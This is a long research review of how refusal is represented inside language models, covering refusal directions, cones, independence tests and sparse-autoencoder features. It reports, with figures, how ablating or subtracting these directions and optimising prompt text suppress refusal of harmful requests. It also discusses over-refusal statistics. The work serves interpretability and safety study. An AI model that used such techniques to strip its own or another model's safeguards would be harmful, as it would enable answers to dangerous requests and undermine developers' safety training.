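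One direction was enough to control refusal triggered by safety training. It induced refusal of harmless questions nearly as well as larger sets of directions did, and ablating it suppressed refusal of harmful requests whether or not the model was instructed to refuse anything harmful. All three extraction methods gave effective directions in Qwen, but only k-means and singular value decomposition did in Llama.

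Principal component analysis was probably less reliable because it discards the average difference before it looks for directions, and because it favours directions along which the data vary widely. Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in OLMo 3 was among the 10% of directions along which activations vary least. If Llama is similar, a search for large variation could easily miss its refusal direction.

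This result is compatible with the refusal cones. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated the directions in a cone one at a time to see how many would suppress refusal. If every direction in a five-dimensional cone does so on its own, ablating any one of them is enough. Wang and colleagues themselves interpret the success of several extraction methods as a sign that distinct directions can control refusal. That inference is weaker than the cone result because different methods can return nearly the same vector, and Wang and colleagues don't report the cosines between their directions.

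A steering dimensionality of one also doesn't mean that the model uses only one signal. Once a single direction suppresses nearly all refusals, the score has little room to rise, whatever the other directions do. Small gains would also be hard to detect, because with 50 prompts and three responses to each, a success rate of 90% has a standard error of about 2 to 4 points. In Qwen, ablating three or five directions began to make the text incoherent, so the evidence that the effect of ablation had levelled off comes mainly from comparing one direction with two.

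### Refusing because of an instruction

A model can also refuse a harmless question because someone told it to refuse everything. Wang and colleagues looked for directions behind this kind of refusal. They generated 200 harmless questions, had a model write both refusals and helpful answers to them, and kept 200 pairs of responses. They compared activations at the end of the refusals with those at the end of the answers.

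Even five k-means directions did not reliably control refusal. In Llama, the effect of adding the directions grew with their number up to about three and then levelled off, while ablating them had little effect in any of the four settings. In Qwen, ablation changed whether the model refused but also made many responses incoherent. Ablating the directions for safety-triggered refusal also barely reduced refusal when the model was instructed to refuse everything.

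Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal outside safety contexts has a richer geometry, but their Llama results suggest a simpler explanation, that the extraction method may have missed a good direction for instructed refusal. The five directions it found in Llama did not suppress refusal even of plain harmful requests. A single direction is known to work for those requests, so the method evidently missed it. The failure of these five directions therefore doesn't rule out that five others would be enough.

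The choice of token could explain this failure. The safety directions came from the end of the prompt, while the directions for instructed refusal came from the end of a finished response. By that point, an apology and a helpful answer differ in length, subject and wording, so ablating those differences need not affect the decision to refuse. A better test would compare activations at the end of the prompt with and without the instruction to refuse.

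Instructed refusal may also be hard to ablate for a reason unrelated to the number of directions. The instruction stays in the prompt, and every layer can access it through attention. Wang and colleagues ablated directions only in the middle third of the layers by default, so later layers could still recover the information.

The number of distinct refusal directions depends on whether one compares their angles or their steering effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 refusal categories and found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them, but steering along the different directions had similar effects.

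### When one direction is not enough

Winninger reports the clearest counterexamples to a steering dimensionality of one. Winninger ablated one, three or five of the directions derived from a classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests, then measured the attack success rate on harmful requests without a jailbreak.

| Model | No ablation | One difference-in-means direction | One direction from the classifier | Three | Five |
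|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

One direction had a large effect in the three smaller models but little effect in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. Winninger suggests that larger models encode complex behaviours in subspaces with more dimensions.

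Size can't be the whole explanation, because Arditi and colleagues nearly eliminated refusal with one direction in models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. The Qwen 3 models differ from those in that they write out long reasoning before they answer. Winninger took activations at the last token of the input, before this reasoning began, so a decision that formed later might depend on directions that were not yet visible. But the smaller Qwen 3 models reason too, and ablating one direction had a large effect on them. (The result for the 1.7-billion-parameter model is less informative, since ablating random directions also made it more compliant.)

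The way Winninger chose the layers is another possible explanation. Winninger chose them by how accurately a classifier separated harmful from harmless requests at each layer, and describes this procedure as "extremely basic", whereas Arditi and colleagues selected directions by their effect on refusal. A direction can classify well without influencing behaviour, so a search based on behaviour might find a single direction that controls refusal in Qwen 3 8B.

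It is also hard to tell from the table how many directions are needed to control refusal. The method fully removed only the leading direction and partially removed the others, according to their importance to the classifier, so removing "five" directions means removing less than five in full. In the 14-billion-parameter model, this still left most refusals in place. Refusal in that model might involve many more directions, or the method might have found the wrong ones.

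Winninger's comparison with refusal cones suggests that an intervention's success depends heavily on which directions it uses, not just on how many. In Qwen 3 8B, going from one to five directions found by a version of the cone search raised the attack success rate only from 23% to 34%. With the classifier's directions, the same step raised it from 20% to 73%. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2025) found that ablating several directions suppresses refusal more than ablating one, even though the directions were closely aligned.

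Results on other recent models are also mixed. Reblitz-Richardson eliminated refusal in OLMo 3 7B with one direction, but this was an easy test because the model's refusal rate was only 25% to begin with. In Gemma-4-31B, Young's difference-in-means edit failed but another kind of edit succeeded, so the model's refusals were not unusually robust in general. One well-chosen direction is often enough to control refusal, but difference-in-means doesn't always find it.

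### How the intervention affects the count

A direction can be sufficient to control refusal under one intervention but not under another. Subtracting a direction can push the projection onto it below its usual range, so a large enough subtraction might suppress refusal even if the direction is only loosely related to refusal and ablating it would have little effect.

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) tested three mixture-of-experts models, including GPT-OSS 20B. These models replace the MLP in each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Subtracting one difference-in-means vector gave attack success rates of 65% to 95%, depending on the model and system prompt. One direction was sufficient under subtraction, but we can't tell from these figures whether ablating it would have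 been enough.

Marbut and colleagues also computed vectors from the output of individual experts. When they chose the best expert from anywhere in the model, its vector had on average 78% of the full vector's effect. When they were limited to the full vector's layer and token position, the figure was 54%. Vectors from different places in a network can thus each suppress many refusals, much as different directions in a cone can.

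Li and Kasneci (2026) compared one, two, four and eight dimensions in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, but the comparison may not settle how many are useful. They studied how steering a model towards an unrelated behaviour can make it comply with harmful requests more often. They searched for the part of the steering vector responsible and removed it before steering. In one test, they used Qwen2.5 7B and a vector for power-seeking behaviour.

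| Dimensions removed from the steering vector | Change in attack success rate, in points | Change in the steered behaviour, on a 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.9 | +1.10 |
| 1 | −6.8 | +1.11 |
| 2 | −8.7 | +0.49 |
| 4 | −6.8 | +0.96 |
| 8 | −6.0 | +0.95 |

Both changes are relative to the model without steering. Removing one dimension fully preserved the intended behaviour and made the model safer than that baseline. Li and Kasneci conclude that removing more dimensions has no meaningful safety benefit.

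The comparison can't show how many dimensions refusal has, because removing any number of dimensions from a single fixed vector has the same effect as removing one suitably chosen direction. For example, removing the first two dimensions of (3, 4, 5) leaves (0, 0, 5). Ablating the single direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives the same result, since the projection is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 and 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0). A one-dimensional search can therefore reach every result that an eight-dimensional search can, so the differences between the rows must come from how well each search went. This equivalence doesn't hold when researchers ablate directions from a model's activations, because the activations vary from prompt to prompt and no single direction matches the removed part in all of them.

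Li and Kasneci's results are more informative about which direction to remove than about how many. Averaged over three steered behaviours and seven attack conditions, steering raised Qwen2.5 7B's attack success rate from 24.5% to 35.0%. Removing the standard refusal direction from the steering vectors lowered it only to 33.6%, while removing a single learned direction instead lowered it to 15.7%, below the rate without steering.

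### Training can change the number

The number of directions needed to control refusal may differ between models if it depends on how each model learned to refuse. Labunets tested this in OLMo 2 1B by subtracting the average harmless activation from each harmful prompt's activation and measuring the stable rank of these differences. The stable rank was between about 1 and 3, so a large share of the differences' total squared length lay along one direction.

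Labunets then fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Every run used the same questions, but the refusals had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words, depending on the run. To compare the runs fairly, Labunets examined each one at the earliest checkpoint where the model refused at least 60% of the time.

Ablating one difference-in-means direction was less effective after training on more varied openings. Labunets varied the openings deliberately and kept the questions fixed, so the experiment is better causal evidence than a comparison of existing models. The result could also help explain why studies of different models have conflicting results, since developers train their models on different refusals.

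The experiment used one small model and very few questions, and Labunets ablated only one direction at a time. It is therefore unclear whether a researcher would have to remove several directions from models trained on varied refusals, or whether one would still be enough if found by a method other than averaging.

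## Why orthogonal directions need not be independent

The basis vectors of a refusal cone are orthogonal because the search forces them to be, so their angles can't show whether they belong to separate mechanisms. Orthogonality guarantees only that ablating one direction doesn't change an activation's component along the other at the layer where the ablation happens. Later layers compute their outputs from the altered activation, and those outputs can change that component.

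### How later layers connect orthogonal directions

Suppose an activation has components a = 1 and b = 1 along two orthogonal directions. A unit in a later layer computes

max(0, a + b − 1)

and adds the result to b. Normally the unit outputs 1, so b becomes 2. If a researcher ablates the first direction, a is 0 and b is still 1 when the activation reaches the unit, which now outputs 0. So b stays at 1, half its normal value, although the ablation never touched it directly.

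The influence runs only one way, because the unit adds nothing to a. The influence also depends on the input. When a = 1 and b = 0, the unit outputs 0 with or without the ablation, so an experiment using only such prompts would show no connection.

To look for this effect in real models, Wollschläger and colleagues used their gradient search to find a refusal direction exactly orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. They then ran 128 harmful instructions and recorded, at every layer, the cosine between each direction and the activation at the last token. Ablating the new direction weakened the difference-in-means direction in later layers, and ablating the difference-in-means direction weakened the new one. Orthogonal directions also affected each other in two more models, tested with a larger set of harmful requests.

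The result shows that orthogonal directions can interact, but it doesn't show how. Ablating either direction makes the model less likely to refuse, and late activations partly reflect the reply the model is about to give. The other direction may therefore weaken because the upcoming reply has changed, rather than because it depends directly on the ablated one.

### Representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues responded with a stricter criterion, representational independence. Let x be the activation at some layer in a normal run, and let x₋ᵥ be the activation at the same layer when a researcher ablates v there and at every earlier layer. Two directions r and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer in the set,

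cos(x, r) = cos(x₋ᵥ, r) and cos(x, v) = cos(x₋ᵣ, v)

Ablating either direction must leave the other as strongly expressed as before, whatever the layers in between compute.

To find such directions, they added a term to the search that penalises violations:

penalty = average over layers of [cos(x, r) − cos(x₋ᵥ, r)]² + [cos(x, v) − cos(x₋ᵣ, v)]²

Squaring makes increases and decreases count equally, and a change of 0.2 counts four times as much as a change of 0.1. The new direction still had to meet the search's original aims.

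The penalty covers only the first 90% of layers, because applying it closer to the output constrained the model too much. Some layers have to be exempt, since an ablation that turns a refusal into an answer must change the last activations. The directions may therefore still interact in the final layers, which turn a decision into words.

### What the search found

In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction that was nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction, in that ablating either one barely affected the other. They then searched for more, requiring each new direction to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and those already found. Results varied widely between runs, so they trained five candidates for each new direction and kept the one that suppressed refusal best on a validation set.

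The search found several such directions in each model tested. Ablating any one of them raised the attack success rate well above the rate for random vectors, but directions found later had smaller effects. Each new direction has to satisfy more constraints, which makes the search harder. The models may also contain only a few directions that contribute to refusal independently.

Even the first independent direction was fairly weak. Ablating it gave a success rate of about 36%, while ablating the difference-in-means direction gave at least 53% in all seven models. Directions found without requiring independence were about as effective as the difference-in-means direction, so much of their effect may have come from something they shared with it.

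Removing the independent directions together had a larger effect than removing any one alone. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose with each additional direction removed. It exceeded the rate for difference-in-means at four directions, and further directions added less. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal rather than one mechanism in several forms.

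The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because a model with only one refusal mechanism could produce the same pattern. In the imaginary model, refusal depends on a single direction w, with five orthogonal vectors arranged evenly around it. Ablating one vector removes 20% of the projection onto w, ablating two removes 40%, and ablating all five removes everything. The success rate would rise with every vector ablated and then level off. The comparison with difference-in-means directions doesn't exclude this explanation, because directions from neighbouring layers may be so similar that removing several has little more effect than removing one. A better control would ablate the same number of orthogonal refusal directions that fail the independence test.

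Prompts can also suppress an independent direction, without any direct edit to the model's activations. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised text added to harmful requests so that it would both weaken the first independent direction and elicit an answer. The direction's expression fell, and the model complied with 36% of the requests, about as many as when they ablated the direction. But because the text was also optimised to elicit answers, the experiment doesn't show that weakening the direction caused the compliance.

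### What the independence test can miss

Two directions can pass the test and still depend on each other for their effect. If the unit in the worked example instead added its output to a third direction, c, which triggers refusal, ablating a would leave b at 1, and ablating b would leave a at 1. But either ablation would reduce c from 1 to 0, because c depends on both. The test misses this because it measures how strongly each direction is expressed, not how later layers combine them.

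Cosine is also an imperfect measure of how strongly a direction is expressed, because it depends on the length of the whole activation. In the original example, ablating a halves the final value of b. If the activation contains only a and b, its cosine with the second direction still rises from 0.89 to 1. If it also has a third component of 10, the cosine falls from about 0.20 to 0.10, halving as b does. Real activations have thousands of components and are probably closer to the second case, but a change elsewhere in the activation can still change the cosine.

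The choice of tokens also limits the test. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated directions at every token, but their published comparison covers only the last token of the prompt. According to the main text, the penalty also covers only that token, but according to the appendix, it averages over the tokens of the instruction. Neither version covers the reply, where the model refuses or complies. A direction with almost no expression at the measured tokens would pass easily, even if it interacted with the other direction at other tokens.

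Wollschläger and colleagues also trained the directions on the same targets. They produced the target answers to harmful requests by ablating the difference-in-means direction, and the target refusals by adding it. Every new direction was therefore trained to reproduce effects of the direction it was supposed to be independent of. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest using more varied targets or rewarding successful answers instead.

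### Is the ordinary inner product the right measure?

All these cosines rely on the ordinary inner product, also called the dot product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that training gives no general reason to expect its angles to be meaningful. A model scores each possible next token by taking the product of its final activation λ and the token's output vector γ:

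P(token) ∝ exp(λ · γ)

The same probabilities can come from vectors with different angles. Suppose two concepts have the output directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the final activation is (2, 3). The dot products of the activation with these directions are 2 and 3. If we replace the second direction with (1, 1) and the activation with (2, 1), the dot products are still 2 and 3, but the cosine between the directions rises from 0 to 0.71. More generally, we can multiply all output vectors by any invertible matrix and keep the dot products the same by making a compensating change to the activations. Training depends only on the probabilities, which are the same in all these versions.

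Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product by what the directions mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Sex and language are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of male or female and English or French. A causal inner product is one that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. Park and colleagues estimate it as

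⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹w

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. The estimate assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept reveals little about a separable one. Other inner products would also satisfy their conditions, and they had no principle for choosing among them.

They compared the two measures on 27 concepts, such as verb tense, capitalisation and language. In Llama-2 7B, most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under both measures, though the causal inner product did better. In Gemma 2B (an earlier model than the Gemma 2 2B used for the independence tests), only the causal inner product reflected the concepts' meaning. So the same cosine may be informative in one model but misleading in another.

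If this argument extends to safety directions, neither a cosine near 0 nor one of 0.6 shows whether harmfulness and refusal are separate or linked. Ablation also relies on the ordinary inner product, which determines what part of an activation counts as the component along a direction. But whether a model still refuses after an ablation is a fact about its behaviour that holds whichever inner product is right, so intervention results are more secure than conclusions drawn from angles.

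It is unclear how far the argument extends. Park and colleagues studied final activations and output vectors, and left intermediate layers, where researchers usually look for refusal directions, to future work. Llama and similar models rescale each activation by its ordinary length before a layer uses it, so an arbitrary change of coordinates there would alter what the model computes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that whether the argument applies depends on where one measures angles. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys, and one can change their coordinates, which changes their angles, without changing the model's output. This change does not affect the residual stream, so it is not an objection to cosines measured there.

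A causal inner product would also be hard to construct for refusal. The definition requires pairs of words that differ in only one concept, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that a concept like truthfulness has no such pairs. Harmfulness probably has none either.

Later work has weakened the evidence for the causal inner product. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality appears "practically everywhere", including where it should not. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether the causal inner product helps to map concepts from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language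 pairs, it beat a standard method 50.3% of the time, while a version with randomised directions did so 51.0% of the time. This result counts against one use of the causal inner product, on word-level concepts, but it doesn't show that the ordinary inner product is correct.

### Overlap and interference within a layer

Two directions can have a high cosine without interfering, because a model can represent a feature with one vector and measure it with another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates these two roles. Interference depends on the angle between the vector that measures one feature and the vector that represents the other. Suppose a model represents one feature by adding (1, 0) and another by adding (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. A later layer can measure the first with (1, −0.75) and the second with (0, 1.25). Each measuring vector has a dot product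 of 1 with its own feature and 0 with the other, so the layer recovers both exactly.

This matches a result by Park and colleagues. In their theory, steering one concept leaves a causally separable concept unchanged when the dot product of the steering vector and the second concept's output direction is zero. The cosine between two difference-in-means vectors can't test this condition directly, because it compares two vectors of the same kind rather than a steering vector and an output direction.

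How often two features occur together matters as well. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the interference between two sparse-autoencoder features as

cosine × share of inputs on which both are active × average product of their strengths on those inputs

If the product of two features' activations averages 4 when both are active, two features with a cosine of 0.5 that are both active on 1% of inputs have an interference of 0.02. Two features with a cosine of 0.05 that are always active together have an interference of 0.2, ten times as much. However, the formula describes overlap within one layer. It gives 0 for any orthogonal pair, so it would leave out the effect of the later unit in the worked example.

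### Directions in series and in parallel

If several directions do affect refusal separately, a model could combine them in two basic ways. In a series arrangement, removing any one direction stops the model from refusing. In a parallel arrangement, the model still refuses until all of them are removed.

A threshold can produce either arrangement. Suppose a harmful request produces a signal of 1 along each of three directions, and the model refuses if their sum reaches the threshold.

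| Threshold | Directions to ablate to stop refusal | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Any one | Series |
| 2 | Any two | Between the two |
| 1 | All three | Parallel |

The three directions could be representationally independent in every row, so testing for that independence doesn't reveal the arrangement. Adding a direction isn't a reliable test either, because a signal of 3 along one direction reaches all three thresholds. Strong steering can therefore induce refusal even in a series arrangement.

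None of the studies of refusal directions set out to distinguish these arrangements, so matching their results to one or the other is an interpretation. Most single-ablation results fit the series arrangement. Arditi and colleagues nearly eliminated refusal by removing one direction, and removing any one of many directions in a refusal cone also suppresses it. Pan and colleagues' model stopped refusing PAIR jailbreaks when they removed L14-C6, a secondary direction. This fits too, because the dominant direction was still in place and evidently wasn't enough to produce refusal.

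The independent directions in Gemma 2 2B are harder to explain this way, because removing one stopped only some refusals. This could be because some requests produce stronger signals than others. Suppose the threshold is 2.5, and the signals total 3 for one request and 6 for a more blatant one. If removing a direction takes away a third of each total, 2 and 4 remain, so the model answers the first request and still refuses the second.

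Winninger had to ablate several directions in Qwen 3 8B to stop most refusals, which looks more like a parallel arrangement. But the directions can't all be equally effective backups, because removing the later ones without the first had much less effect.

A rising success rate can also come from averaging over different requests. In one of Winninger's comparisons, each direction came from a cluster of harmful prompts on similar topics. Ablating one, three and five of these directions in Qwen 3 4B gave success rates of 45%, 63% and 91%. Every request may have had several backup directions, or refusals on each topic may have depended on a single direction, so that removing more directions stopped refusals on more topics. In the second case, the average would suggest a parallel arrangement even though no request had a backup.

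Testing the same requests under every combination of ablations would separate these explanations. A request has a true backup if the model still refuses it when either of two directions is ablated alone but answers it when both are ablated. The published success rates are averages over requests, so they don't show how many requests meet this condition. Whether directions back each other up may also depend on training, and some defences try to create backups.

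## Directions for different kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. A text-only model can't transcribe a recording, and no model can explain how to fix "this" unless the user says what "this" is. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues tested whether such refusals have their own directions in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model.

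### Eleven sets of prompts

From four public collections, Joad and colleagues built 11 sets of prompts:

- Six safety sets: one from WildGuardMix, one from CoCoNot, and four from SORRY-Bench that cover hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice.
- Two CoCoNot sets about missing capability. "Unsupported" requests need an ability that the model lacks, and "humanizing" requests treat it as a person.
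- Two CoCoNot sets about missing information, with "incomplete" and "indeterminate" requests.
- One XSTest set intended to cover over-refusal.

Each set's direction is the difference between the mean activations on 32 prompts from that set and on 32 harmless prompts, measured at a template token near the start of the reply.

The over-refusal label is doubtful. The main text describes the over-refusal dataset as harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse, but according to the appendix, its non-compliant examples are XSTest's unsafe prompts. If the appendix is right, the direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them, and the dataset belongs with the safety sets.

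### How similar the directions are

In Gemma, the cosines between the 11 directions are typically 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest is −0.06, between the incomplete and XSTest sets, and the highest is 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. A clustering algorithm sorted the directions into two groups, one for the six safety sets and XSTest and the other for the four sets about missing capability or information. The published cosines average 0.71 within the first group, 0.64 within the second and 0.42 between them.

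Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences, because directions from repeated samples of the same set had average cosines above 0.95. (Some sets have only about 50 prompts, so their samples of 32 must overlap, which raises the figure.)

A cosine near 0.5 is also weak evidence that two kinds of refusal have something in common, because every set except XSTest uses the same pool of harmless prompts. Subtracting the same harmless average from both sets pushes the cosine up, although the shared average in Chua and colleagues' reply directions pushed it down. For example, if two sets and the harmless prompts have the unrelated averages (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the two directions are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1) before scaling, and their cosine is 0.5.

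The source of the prompts matters too. Joad and colleagues point out that CoCoNot's safety set clusters with the safety group, so the clusters don't simply follow the collections. But that set has an average cosine of 0.64 with the other CoCoNot sets, compared with 0.38 for the rest of the safety group. The way CoCoNot's prompts are written probably affects the directions.

These cosines look much lower than those of Zhao and colleagues, whose harmfulness directions varied between categories of harm but whose refusal directions hardly did (one category had an average cosine of 0.89). The two studies agree better when we compare only kinds of harm. Joad and colleagues' four SORRY-Bench directions have an average cosine of 0.81, and both studies took their refusal directions from the template. The low values come mostly from comparing refusals of harm with refusals for other reasons. Results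 also differ between models, since harmfulness directions varied more between categories in Qwen2 and Llama 3 than in Llama 2.

### Adding any of the directions

Joad and colleagues compared the directions' effects by steering the models on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The unmodified model had refused half of the prompts in each group. They used the WildGuard classifier to evaluate the new responses.

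At the highest strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse 92–100% of harmful prompts and 93–100% of harmless ones. In Llama, the ranges were 65–100% and 70–100%. Ten directions had a similar effect in Qwen, but the one for incomplete requests left both rates near 50%, where they began.

Weaker steering shows the differences between directions better, because strong steering can make a model refuse nearly everything. At a strength of 30 in Gemma, all directions gave 91–99% refusal of harmful prompts, but over-refusal was 56–82% for the safety group and 38–40% for the other four. The other four mainly needed more strength. The humanizing direction at a strength of 60 gave 100% refusal and 66% over-refusal, close to the 98% and 66% that the crime direction, from the safety group, gave at 30. So the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal is nearly the same for both groups.

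This experiment shows that each direction can cause refusal, but not that each contributes to refusals in ordinary use, because strong steering also produces refusals along directions that only partly overlap with the one that controls refusal.

### Wording more than occurrence

The directions differed more clearly in the reasons the model gave for refusing. When asked how to steal from an old lady, a model steered along the humanizing direction replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it couldn't understand the question.

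Joad and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons for refusal on 25 harmful prompts per direction. In Gemma, the humanizing and unsupported directions led to refusals about capability in every case, and the incomplete direction led to complaints about unclear requests in 76%. The safety directions mostly led to refusals about harm. The effect was less consistent in other models. In Llama, the most common reason under the humanizing direction was safety, at 48%.

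Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, isolated the effect on wording by using prompts about the model itself, such as questions about its system prompt, that Gemma 2 9B already refused. Adding a harmful-content direction raised the frequency of phrases about danger or illegality from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful prompts raised the frequency of phrases such as "as an AI" only from 0.21 to 2.75. Each condition used just ten prompts, but the increase in phrases about danger or illegality appeared in all ten at the highest strength.

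### Removing the safety direction

In an ablation test, Joad and colleagues removed one direction derived from safety prompts and measured how often each model still refused 47 prompts from each set.

| Prompts | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Indeterminate | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Unsupported | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| CoCoNot safety | 15% | 43% | 17% |
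| The other six sets | 0–11% | 2–30% | 0–11% |

They put the refusal rate that remains on the four non-safety sets after removing the safety direction at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, and infer that these refusals depend on further components. The pattern is clearest in Gemma because the prompts were ones it had refused. Its rates therefore started at 100%, and removing the safety direction also stopped more than half of its non-safety refusals. Llama and Qwen have no such baseline and may have answered some of these prompts even with the direction intact. Llama also kept refusing 43% of the CoCoNot safety prompts, about the same rate as on the non-safety sets.

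A refusal that remains after ablation also may not come from another refusal direction. Ablation can't enable a text-only model to hear a recording or reveal what a vague request refers to. In such cases, the most helpful reply may be to explain the limitation or ask for clarification, but WildGuard sometimes counts these replies as refusals. Joad and colleagues found that human annotators disagreed about many of them.

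They also ablated each set's direction separately and tested the effect on refused prompts from all 11 sets. In Gemma, ablating any single direction stopped at most about 14% of refusals. They conclude that directions from single sets transfer poorly, but these directions seem to fail on their own sets as well. Ablating the advice direction stopped none of the 227 refusals, although the test pool included advice prompts. Ablating the WildGuardMix direction stopped 2.5% of refusals within the safety group, while ablating a direction from 32 other WildGuardMix prompts, filtered by whether the recorded response was a refusal, stopped 96% of those refusals. The choice of prompts within a category can evidently matter more than the category.

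That also complicates the claim that a mixture of all 11 sets reveals a shared component. The main text reports that ablating a mixed direction stopped 70–87% of refusals, depending on the model. In the appendix, ablating directions from evenly mixed sets stopped only 35–46% on average over five samples. The 70–87% figures match the results for other selections of data, and the matching selection for Qwen used only WildGuardMix.

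Khindkar and Povarova found a neater separation in Gemma by removing 250 sparse-autoencoder features at a time. Removing the features associated with harmful content lowered refusal of harmful prompts from 100% to 55% and left refusal of self-reference prompts at 100%. Removing the self-reference features lowered refusal of self-reference prompts to 35% and left refusal of harmful prompts at 95%. But these rates came from matching phrases. According to a model judge, removing the self-reference features mostly turned formal refusals into evasive answers, and only 10% of the responses became neither refusals nor evasive answers. Much of the apparent drop in refusal was therefore again a change in wording.

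### Shared and specific latents

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to investigate why such different directions have similar effects. The features of a sparse autoencoder, called latents, are inactive on most tokens, and a latent "fires" when its value is above zero. For each set, the researchers scored every latent by

score = (share of refused harmful prompts on which it fires) − (share of answered harmless prompts on which it fires)

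A latent that fires on 28 of 32 refused prompts and 4 of 32 answered ones scores 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75. "Harmful" here includes every prompt the model should decline.

Joad and colleagues made a steering vector for each set by averaging the activation-space directions of its ten highest-scoring latents. In Gemma, these vectors raised refusal to 71–100% and over-refusal to 65–100%. Random latents had much weaker effects, which did not grow steadily with steering strength. The paper also lists random vectors in activation space as a control, but discusses results only for the random latents. In a related control by Khindkar and Povarova, setting selected latents to their typical values on refused prompts caused refusals on 14–16% of 50 harmless questions, while random latents caused none in 150 attempts.

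Steering Llama with the latents for help with crimes made it refuse 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones, so these latents didn't act as a simple control for refusal.

Joad and colleagues looked for a shared core by listing the 1,000 highest-scoring of the 16,384 latents in Gemma's autoencoder for each set. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 latents appeared in all 11 lists. They interpret these as reusable refusal features, and the rest as features specific to a style or subject.

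The core may be much smaller than this. Khindkar and Povarova used an autoencoder of the same size, and at layer 20 only about 91 of its latents fire on a typical token. Since the scores come from one token per prompt, many latents may never fire in either group and so score exactly 0. If the lists of 1,000 include these ties, the same inactive latents could fill the remaining places in each list.

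The overlaps between the lists also don't explain how similar the directions are. At layer 20, the hate speech list shares 936 latents with the humanizing list and only 771 with the CoCoNot safety list, even though the hate speech direction has a cosine of 0.42 with the humanizing direction and 0.88 with the CoCoNot safety direction.

GPT-4 labelled the main latents based on the prompts that activated them most. Labels for the shared latents included disinformation and requests that violate policy, and labels for the specific ones included harassment, stock-market advice and audio transcription. Many of these labels describe what the user asks for, not how the model refuses. They also depend on which prompts GPT-4 is given. For example, it labelled one latent as missing input when given prompts from all collections, but as malware and the exposure of private data when given only prompts about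 crimes.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, selected features by intervening on them before interpreting them, because a plausible label may be unrelated to a feature's causal effect. They found that suppressing features for harm also suppressed refusal features later in the model, a kind of dependency that counting shared latents does not reveal.

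### Over-refusal depends on the task

A model may refuse to translate a sentence or judge its sentiment because the sentence itself sounds dangerous. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem studied such refusals in Llama 3.1 8B by putting the same kinds of text in different tasks.

Over-refusal varied widely between tasks. The model wrongly refused 37% of translation requests, 28% of sentiment requests and 24% of requests for keywords, but less than 2% of requests to shuffle words or label parts of speech. It refused none of the decryption tasks, perhaps because the cipher hid the alarming words.

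Ablating a general refusal direction cut refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. Separately, Maskey and colleagues compared how this approach and steering adapted to each task affected over-refusal.

| | No intervention | General direction ablated | Task-specific steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 65% | 20% | 30% |

Ablation removed more correct refusals than mistaken ones. Only steering within a task-specific subspace removed all the mistaken refusals, but it also removed more than half of the correct ones, and it requires knowing which task the user has set. The samples were small, and each result comes from a single run.

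Maskey and colleagues' explanation is that the model groups activations by task in its middle layers, and the activations for a wrongly refused prompt are close to those for answered prompts from the same task. The small shift towards refusal then differs between tasks. In Llama, one direction captured 80% of the variation among the tasks' harmful-refusal directions but only 47% among their over-refusal directions.

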